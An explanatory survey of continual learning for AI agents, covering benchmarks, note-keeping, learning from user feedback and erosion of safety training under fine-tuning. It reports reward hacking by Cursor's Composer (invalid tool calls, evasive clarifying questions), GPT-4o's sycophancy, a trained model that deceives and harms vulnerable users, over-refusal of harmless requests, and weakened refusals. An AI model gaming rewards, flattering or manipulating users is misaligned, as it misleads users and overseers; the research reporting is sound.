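The leaderboard still lists only the paper's original 12 systems, and the newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, dates from April 2026. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, tests later models. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments draw on earlier files, preferences and lessons. All the models had frozen weights, and their harnesses kept notes and skills from one task to the next.

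The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one try at each. When it could revise its work once after feedback, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 33.2%.

These scores understate how much of the work the agents got right. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and the checklists average 27 items. If its errors were independent, an agent that got each item right 98% of the time would pass only about 58% of assignments. An agent that fails the first assignment also fails the other four without seeing them. More importantly, the researchers didn't run the same agents with their memories wiped between tasks, which they say is needed to isolate learning. The scores therefore measure how well current agents do long, connected work, but not how much they learned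 from it.

The harness made a large difference. With the same six models and the chance to revise, agents passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than memory, so the gap doesn't show which way of keeping notes is best. But it does mean a poor result in one harness is weak evidence of what a model could learn in another.

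Whether memory appears to help also depends on which tasks researchers choose. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares task sequences built so that earlier solutions, evidence or workflows can be reused later with ordinary sequences, where reuse isn't guaranteed. The sequences built for reuse showed clear differences between memory designs. The ordinary ones showed little difference, and on them memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made the agent worse. Accounting work is probably a mixture, since the January close is good preparation for the February close but not for answering an unexpected letter from a tax inspector.

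*ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains with 100 connected subtasks each, likewise reports that working through the subtasks in order usually helps, but that the benefit varies widely between models and domains.

### Learning a board game from notes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a single unfamiliar task. Its benchmark, EBR-bench, has an agent repeatedly play the opening of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. The opening has 21 objectives. The agent gets the rules, a card database and a folder for notes. Only the last playthroughs count, so the agent can use the earlier ones to experiment.

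Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the start, far below an experienced human's 20 objectives. They kept making the same mistake of chasing objectives while letting the game wear down their deck of cards. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score.

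Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. Of these tests, this is about the closest to the accountant writing down her procedure. With the guide, the agents achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later guide with specific step-by-step instructions helped more. So in July, models could make some use of lessons written by a person, but could not write useful ones themselves.

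An outside audit that month found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping their notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing agents that get ten playthroughs with agents that get two and have to score well right away. At the time of the audit, the agents with ten playthroughs scored the same or worse. But in October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models achieved two to three more. Epoch AI attributes part of the improvement to better notes.

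Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have also scored above the median human on average. Epoch AI reports that Astra at first got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. The best human player had used the same card. Finding such a card is arguably one purpose of practice, but the card let players skip most of the skills Epoch AI wanted to test.

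ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, provides similar evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. But Astra was learning within a single puzzle, which is easier than keeping a lesson for months.

### What text leaves out

Text seems to be a better place than weights to store plain facts. O'Neill and colleagues' model used invented facts far more reliably when they were in its input than when it had to rely on its weights.

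Skills, however, may be hard to teach through written instructions. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the way users have to teach a language model to an imagined way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

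Written notes are limited partly because people can't describe everything they know. A note to "look for figures that seem off" doesn't pass on an experienced accountant's ability to spot them. A model with frozen weights can follow a note only by using abilities it already has, so notes work best when they specify which of those abilities to apply.

Summaries also lose information that could have been written down. Patel complains that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it. The accountant's assistant could keep the rule about December estimates but lose the reason for it, and so apply the rule to a supplier who has already billed.

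The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to both points in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He suggests writing the reasons that would otherwise be lost beside the code, where the model will see them before it changes anything. In the saxophone analogy, he argues, a model's user can send in exactly the same student as many times as she likes, with hundreds of thousands of words of instructions and the ability to build tools. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

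This is a good answer for problems that a program can solve, but Mowshowitz, rather than the model, does most of the learning. It also depends on someone doing that work for each skill, which few accountants would do.

### Moving text into the weights

A developer can also keep new information as text at first and train it into the model later. Context distillation trains a model to answer without a text in its input as it would with the text there. In one version, Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, the trained model answered direct questions about recent disasters almost as well as a model with the right article in its input. It no longer had to find and read the article, but changing its weights made forgetting a risk again.

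Test-time training changes a system's weights while it is working. It treats the incoming material as training data, for instance by having the network predict each next piece and learn from its errors. This is continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes afterwards. Transformer describes one design, Google's Titans, in which a small memory network runs beside a frozen main model and updates its own weights when an input differs from what it predicted. A bill for ten times the usual amount would change those weights much more than a routine invoice would. Transformer describes this design as much cheaper than a giant context window.

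Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Fast weights change immediately in response to new information, while slow weights hold steady to protect older knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard models on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea was not new and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also warned that when several parts learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, doubted that the method would be enough by itself.

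Nobody has yet run methods like these on Continual Learning Bench, though Asawa and colleagues hope others will add them. So there is no direct comparison, on the same realistic work, between a system that changes its weights and one that keeps good notes.

### Is learning on the job the bottleneck?

Patel's saxophone analogy was part of his argument in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was "a huge huge problem" and the main reason that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at tasks such as choosing clips. They improved during a session as he corrected them, but lost those improvements when it ended. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would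 be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

Mowshowitz agreed that the problem was unsolved but thought that current models could transform the economy anyway, because people would work around the models' weaknesses. He suggested that Patel collect examples of his corrections and put them in the model's input at the start of each session. He also pointed out that companies spend years training people, but hardly anyone had put that much effort into teaching a model one job. He was inclined to bet on success before Patel's date of 2032.

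On Continual Learning Bench, the best system closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score by keeping the whole history in view. This simple measure helps, as Mowshowitz said, but falls well short of what a good employee would learn, as Patel said. The benchmark doesn't test Patel's claim about employment, and it has no task like recognising a good clip, where the lesson is a matter of taste.

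Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose response Mowshowitz quotes, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what RL does. He thinks AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but that both are differences of degree. The EBR-bench notes fit his point about judging work. The agents had a rulebook and a clear goal, but still recorded anecdotes because they could not tell which events had mattered.

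Other prominent people were similarly divided. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast later in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, called the subject a distraction for researchers and expected scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

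The change in EBR-bench results between July and October is the best evidence for Amodei and Lambert's view. Better models began to learn from their own notes, even though the benchmark added no new learning mechanism. But the benchmark covers only one board game, and Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives came from one setting. With 2026 nearly over, the published results probably fall short of the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted.

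Patel's emphasis shifted. In June he had expected a "huge discontinuity" in the models' value once someone solved continual learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared it to in-context learning, which appeared in 2020 and has improved ever since. He expected a laboratory to release something called continual learning in 2026, rivals to copy it quickly, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He now also asked why AI companies would pay for practice environments to teach models each common program if they expected models to learn on the job soon.

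The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the date. He estimated a 50% chance of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up the research. None of the benchmarks can test that directly.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the whole approach. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton considers the term "continual learning" redundant because he thinks all learning is continual. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual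 backpropagation.

Experiments on frozen models with notes can't test that last claim. Dohare and colleagues' experiments on continual backpropagation don't establish it either, because they were about loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

People seem to be most useful to agents at the start, after which practice can take a system further than they could. In July, an expert's guide helped the board-game agents when their own practice did not. Yu and colleagues' robots first learned from people, then outperformed human operators through practice. But robots can practise all day, while the accountant closes her books only twelve times a year. An assistant that relied mainly on its own attempts would have to learn far more from each one than current systems do.

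## What happens when a system learns from its users day after day?

Suppose the assistant fails to match a payment, and the accountant writes, "Thanks for trying, I'll do it myself." If the system trains every night on the day's successes, it has to decide whether this attempt succeeded. A wrong guess makes the next day's assistant slightly worse, and that assistant's attempts become the next night's training data. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when such updates continue for weeks or months.

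### Working by day, training by night

Kongsilp used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and kept everything they learned in a LoRA adapter. Each simulated day went like this:

1. The model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt.
2. A judge chose which attempts would become lessons.
3. Overnight, the software trained the adapter on the new lessons and replayed recent ones.
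4. The next day's work began with the updated adapter. At regular intervals, usually every morning, the model also took an exam on tasks it never practised.

Kongsilp calls one run of this cycle a life. Most of the 127 lives lasted 14 days, and a few lasted a year.

In most lives the smaller model worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. It received a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and had 15 steps to search, browse and buy. The exam score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases matched 50 requests.

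When purchases were assessed by their true outcomes, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run still scored 61 after a year. A deployed system would rarely have access to the true outcomes, so Kongsilp also let the model assess its own purchases. Its score rose almost as fast at first, reaching 55 by day 7, but fell to 27 by day 14.

Showing the model the user's reaction before it judged itself didn't help. In five year-long runs of this kind, the average score started at 15, peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

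Kongsilp tried three other adapter designs with this self-judging model. One halved the learning rate every four days. The other two froze the adapter every two days and added a new one, either the same size or smaller each time. All four designs, including the original, scored between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14. The drop in scores with frozen adapters doesn't rule out forgetting, because a new adapter can change the model's output even when the old ones stay frozen.

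Bad lessons are a more likely cause. Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in the self-judged lives were failed attempts. But the self-judging model also got a second try at tasks it had judged as failures, and trained on pairs of worse and better attempts. The model judged by true outcomes did neither, so some of the gap may come from this extra training.

The model learned the very simple skill of pressing "Buy Now", but did not get any better at choosing products. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average. After two weeks of training in which its attempts were judged by the true outcome, it bought something in 99% of tasks, and the purchases scored 63. Its average score across all tasks therefore rose from about 13 (0.19 × 67) to about 62 (0.99 × 63), entirely because it finished more purchases. An accountant's judgement is a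 much subtler skill, and might take longer both to learn and to lose.

### Thanks for trying

An alternative to self-judging is a separate judge that the learning model can't influence. Kongsilp trained another small model for this and froze it. It read the user's request and reaction but didn't see the result. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who used one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. After 14 days, four of five lives scored between 34 and 59, each having learned from at most seven lessons.

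Kongsilp then made the simulated user more realistic. When the model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, often politely. In one case the model failed to buy the loafers, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. A second version of the judge gave this the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, so the model trained on the failed attempt that night.

Three of the five lives learned from one to three messages like this on their first night. By the next morning their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. A model that no longer buys anything fails every time, so nearly all the examples it learned from later were failures.

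The third version of the judge first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This test was somewhat too easy, because Kongsilp had built the third version in response to the earlier failure, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers message.

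The new judge worked for a while. On day 14, four of the five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than models that judged themselves.

Failures had stayed at only 2% to 10% of their lessons, but clear approval was rare, so the model got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 when the judge used the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know why the scores faded. The small number of lessons doesn't obviously explain it alone, because the lives with at most seven lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

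Repetition may have contributed to the fade. The replay store held 40 to 50 shopping lessons, so at two new lessons a day the model would have trained on each one for about three weeks. O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching new facts through repetition damaged old ones far more than teaching with varied examples did. Kongsilp suggests giving only two lessons a day to a model whose lessons are judged by the true outcome. This would show whether having few lessons causes the fade even when all of them are correct.

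### When the user can't see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings or orders in a database that the customer never sees. The agent practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer.

Here 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted as lessons were failures, even though the judge had understood the customers correctly. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and sincerely thanked it, although it had not completed the task. However carefully a judge reads a customer's messages, it can't detect a failure from them if the customer didn't know about it.

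An agent that usually fails is especially vulnerable to this. Before any training, the judge detected approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, which sounds like a useful signal. Here is what those rates would mean for agents of different ability, out of 100 tasks:

| Tasks done correctly | Lessons from successes | Lessons from failures | Share of lessons that are failures |
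|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 0.6 | 1% |
| 50 | 25 | 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | 52% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 70% |

As the agent gets worse, its lessons get worse too, even if the customers and the judge behave the same way. A strong model would start near the top of this table, so Kongsilp's results with tiny models probably overstate the danger of learning from users for the best current models.

Even a better model would not solve every case. On airline tasks, the judge detected approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes. One likely reason is that the assistant was sometimes right to refuse the customer's request. An accounting assistant could face the same problem if it correctly refuses to record a family holiday as a business expense.

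### Forgetting, or learning the wrong lesson?

A model's score can fall because it forgot something or because it successfully learned incorrect lessons. The τ²-bench results for the larger model seem to show both. The table gives the percentage of exam tasks that model completed at the start and after 30 days.

| Who chose the lessons | Airline (practised) | Retail (practised) | Telecom (never practised) |
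|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Judge reading the customer's reaction | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |

When lessons were selected by their true outcome, all of them came from successful conversations, yet the telecom score fell by 22 points. This looks like forgetting, because about 72% of the lessons came from airline tasks, and the model improved on those while getting worse at tasks it wasn't practising. The airline collapse in the second row is different. The model was practising airline tasks throughout, but it trained mostly on conversations in which it had failed.

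A reader could not tell from the telecom scores alone which kind of training the model had received. The exams had only 20 airline tasks and 40 tasks in each of the other domains, and each condition had only three lives, so the changes in retail cannot be distinguished from noise.

Forgetting and learning the wrong lessons need different remedies. Replaying stored lessons protects against forgetting, but if those lessons are wrong, replay trains the system on the mistakes again. In one WebShop life that collapsed, performance stayed at zero for 60 days while the system replayed its bad lessons. To find out which problem they have, developers need to keep the lessons and check a sample of them against real outcomes.

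Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Excluding the lives that used the true outcome as judge weakened it to −0.61. Kongsilp notes that the correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from.

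The first night gives better evidence, since all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, compared with none of the other 13. This strongly supports keeping failures out of the lessons, at least for small models learning a simple skill from a user the researcher designed.

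### Products that retrain on their users' behaviour

Cursor has retrained much more capable models on the behaviour of real users. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

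0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people worked as before, the total number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit came from interrupting them less.

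Users' acceptance of suggestions can also be a misleading measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising its Copilot assistant for acceptance alone could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began counting how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code, and reports a 20% improvement on that measure.

Cursor also retrains Composer, its model for whole programming tasks, on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward. At first, the training software discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command to a tool, such as the tool for reading files. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures.

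Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. This behavior is harder to spot than a broken command because a clarifying question is often the right response.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to fool real users than to game a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done. This is fairly convincing for code, which people can run within minutes, but less so for a December estimate that nobody checks until the audit. Cursor's monitoring also caught the problem with the clarifying questions, and users' reactions had been part of the system that produced it.

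Cursor's data has since been used to train a much larger model, Grok 4.5, a joint project with SpaceXAI. Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens recording developers' work with AI agents. This data was collected to train a later release rather than to update a model while people were using it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

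OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

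Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, so the company went ahead. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to reveal that the ratings were misleading.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

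GPT-4o's training had rewarded agreement, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had forgotten how to be candid. Like the τ²-bench customers, people who rated a reply could tell whether it was pleasant to read, but often not whether its advice would turn out well.

Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a Llama model by RL on feedback from simulated users, including some in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and give them harmful replies, while behaving normally with everyone else. A trial that measured only the average rating would probably miss this harm.

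### Which reactions are worth learning from?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They use SDPO, the form of self-distillation in which the teacher's input can include feedback, in this case the user's next message. Each token of the original reply gets a score like the implied reward in SDFT, positive if the message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If the assistant reports a gross amount and the accountant answers, "I asked for net", the probability of "gross" might fall from 0.6 to 0.06 once the model sees her answer. The score is then ln(0.06 / 0.6) ≈ −2.3, which strongly discourages that word. If she changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues confirmed this with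 examples in which a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models, choosing conversations that contained feedback. The 8-billion-weight model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five tests, which covered instruction-following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and general knowledge. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller and the score for mathematics and coding fell by 0.6 points.

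Ordinary SFT on the assistants' replies in the selected conversations lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on four of the five tests, in one case from 37.9 to 18.9. The replies were poor training examples, since some came from weaker models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

In another experiment, the 8-billion-weight model learned three preferences in turn from a simulated user over 1,500 interactions. It kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones. This is much better than Kongsilp's results, and better than those of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, whose model forgot a good deal when it learned four tasks in turn with SDPO. But the three preferences were compatible with one another. They also concerned the kind of reply the user liked, and a user's reaction is the true outcome there because users know whether they like a reply's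 tone.

The same responsiveness makes such a system easy to steer. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its behaviour. They warn that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to corrupt the model. Microsoft faced a crude form of this problem in 2016, when it took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release because users had got it to post racist messages. Tay had repeated some of these messages on request, so the episode is better evidence of how hostile users behave than of how systems learn from them.

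Even a sincere reaction may apply only in certain conditions. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can call for several changes, each with its own scope, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If the accountant writes, "Leave out the cents, and this client is on cash basis", the first instruction may apply to every summary for the board and the second to a single client. A system that trained both into its general behaviour would get other clients' books wrong.

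Kongsilp advises trusting a user's judgment only if the user could check the result, learning nothing from unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes wherever they exist. The accountant's assistant would then learn from her corrections to a payment she has compared with the bank statement, but not from her thanks for an estimate. When the supplier's invoice arrives in January, the system could compare it with the estimate and learn from the difference.

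Kongsilp also proposes learning from what people do next, since a customer who returns a purchase reveals dissatisfaction that they may have been too polite to express. Cursor and GitHub already do something similar when they measure how much generated code users keep. But some consequences take months to appear. By the time an auditor rejects an accounting entry, the model may have trained on it many times, and on later work that copied it.

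## How can further learning weaken a model's safety training?

Suppose someone at the accountant's firm asks the assistant to backdate an invoice so that a sale counts in an earlier year. The assistant should refuse. Developers use SFT and RL to teach a model to follow instructions, answer honestly and refuse harmful requests. These behaviours depend on the same weights as the model's other skills, so later training can damage them just as it can damage its French.

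The accountant would probably notice bad French within days but could go for years without finding out that the assistant would now help with fraud.

### Harmless lessons, fewer refusals

Early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through one collection, Alpaca, the share of responses rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

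Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that the new examples may have taught them to put helpfulness first. In the accountant's recordings, too, people almost always get what they ask for. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca training lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

Refusals may be especially easy to lose. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites later work by Qi and co-authors, who found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. If so, an update that changes how the model begins its answers could undo much of that training.

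Results for newer models are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two Qwen3 models with versions fine-tuned for medicine. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight model, a larger drop. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one medical model, UltraMedical, was safer than the model it came from, while three others were less safe.

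Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, for five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. Both 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they started, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model ended safer, and only the smallest model ended less safe. Developers usually keep the version that does best on the new task, which was generally the final version in these experiments.

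They also found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and that the software that judged safety wrongly counted many of these answers as unsafe. Such a model has lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault but a different one from losing its safety training. Some of the safety losses reported in other papers may be failures of this kind.

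### One update after another

A system that keeps learning would go through many updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests. On average, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B, from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B, and only from 2.1% to 8.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

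The order of training made a large difference. Right after learning science questions, Llama fulfilled 10.4% of the harmful requests if it had learned them first, and an average of 47.7% if it had learned them last. A developer who tests an update on a fresh copy of the model may therefore underestimate how much the same update will weaken the safety training of a copy that has already been updated several times.

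The researchers then added 500 stored examples to each round of training. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless ones that looked suspicious. One method trained the model to reproduce good responses, which meant refusing the harmful requests and helping with the harmless ones. The other used a penalty to keep the model's outputs on these examples close to those of the original model. The table gives averages over three of the six orders. The table's harmless requests are difficult ones, chosen because they resemble harmful requests.

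| Training | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three harmless tasks | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With good responses to copy | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With a penalty on changed outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
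| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The penalty prevented most of the change, which is useful only if the original model behaved well. Mistral had fulfilled half of the harmful requests from the start, and the penalty preserved that behavior too. Copying good responses almost eliminated the harmful answers but made Mistral refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Every method produced similar scores on the three new tasks, so testing only those tasks would have missed these effects.

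Safety losses can also grow with each new round of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five fields in turn. Its score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law, 43.6 after code, 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after science.

The remedy works like gradient projection memory, but it protects the directions that matter for safe behaviour. After each round, the software also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. With this protection, the score still fell by about two points per round, to 81.6 after five rounds. These losses would add up in a system that updates every week.

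General methods against forgetting helped much less. After three rounds, the score was 43.6 with ordinary training, 52.1 with EWC and 85.2 with the new method. Developers apparently have to protect safety specifically, instead of relying on a method that protects old skills in general.

These repeated-update experiments used models released in 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights. They show that harmless updates can add up to a serious loss of safety, but the experiments' percentages are not a reliable estimate for the strongest current models.

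### Is this ordinary forgetting?

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and tests continual-learning methods against it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss. It reports that the internal patterns of activity that accompany refusals weaken quickly when a model trains on even a few harmful examples, and it proposes preserving those patterns during later training. But this evidence comes from deliberately harmful training, where one would expect the model to learn harmful behavior as well as lose its refusals.

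Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results also complicate the proposal. They took the difference between each model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests, and tracked how far its direction turned during training. In Mistral, the penalty on changed outputs kept the direction almost the same (a similarity of 0.976, where 1 means unchanged), yet the model still fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests. Copying good responses turned the direction much further, to 0.718, and the model fulfilled only 1.0%. So a developer can't judge a model's safety by how little this direction has changed.

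### Preparing a model for later training

All of these remedies depend on whoever runs the later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), which instead changes the original safety training so that its effects survive ordinary fine-tuning by someone who takes no precautions.

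Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest average reward. FRPO considers every policy within a certain KL divergence of the current one, since later training could plausibly lead to any of them, and tries to make the worst of these as good as possible. This sounds impractical, but the researchers show that it amounts to replacing the average reward with

−λ log E[exp(−r / λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer, E is the average over the model's answers, and λ is a setting. The smaller λ is, the more the worst answers count. (As in ordinary RL, there is also a penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

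Suppose one policy gets a reward of 0.8 for every answer, while another gets 1 for nine answers out of ten and 0 for the tenth. Under ordinary RL, the second policy scores higher because its average reward is 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the formula gives the first policy 0.8 and the second 0.45.

Occasional bad answers matter because later training can easily make them common. Raising the probability of a bad answer to 0.5 requires a KL divergence of about 0.51 nats if the probability starts at 0.1, and about 2.76 nats if it starts at 0.001.

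Sabbaghi and colleagues gave a Mistral and a Qwen2.5 model safety training with either FRPO or GRPO, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or school mathematics. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals. After the mathematics training, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on that task and the GRPO version 55.5%, so the difference in refusals wasn't because the FRPO models had learned less.

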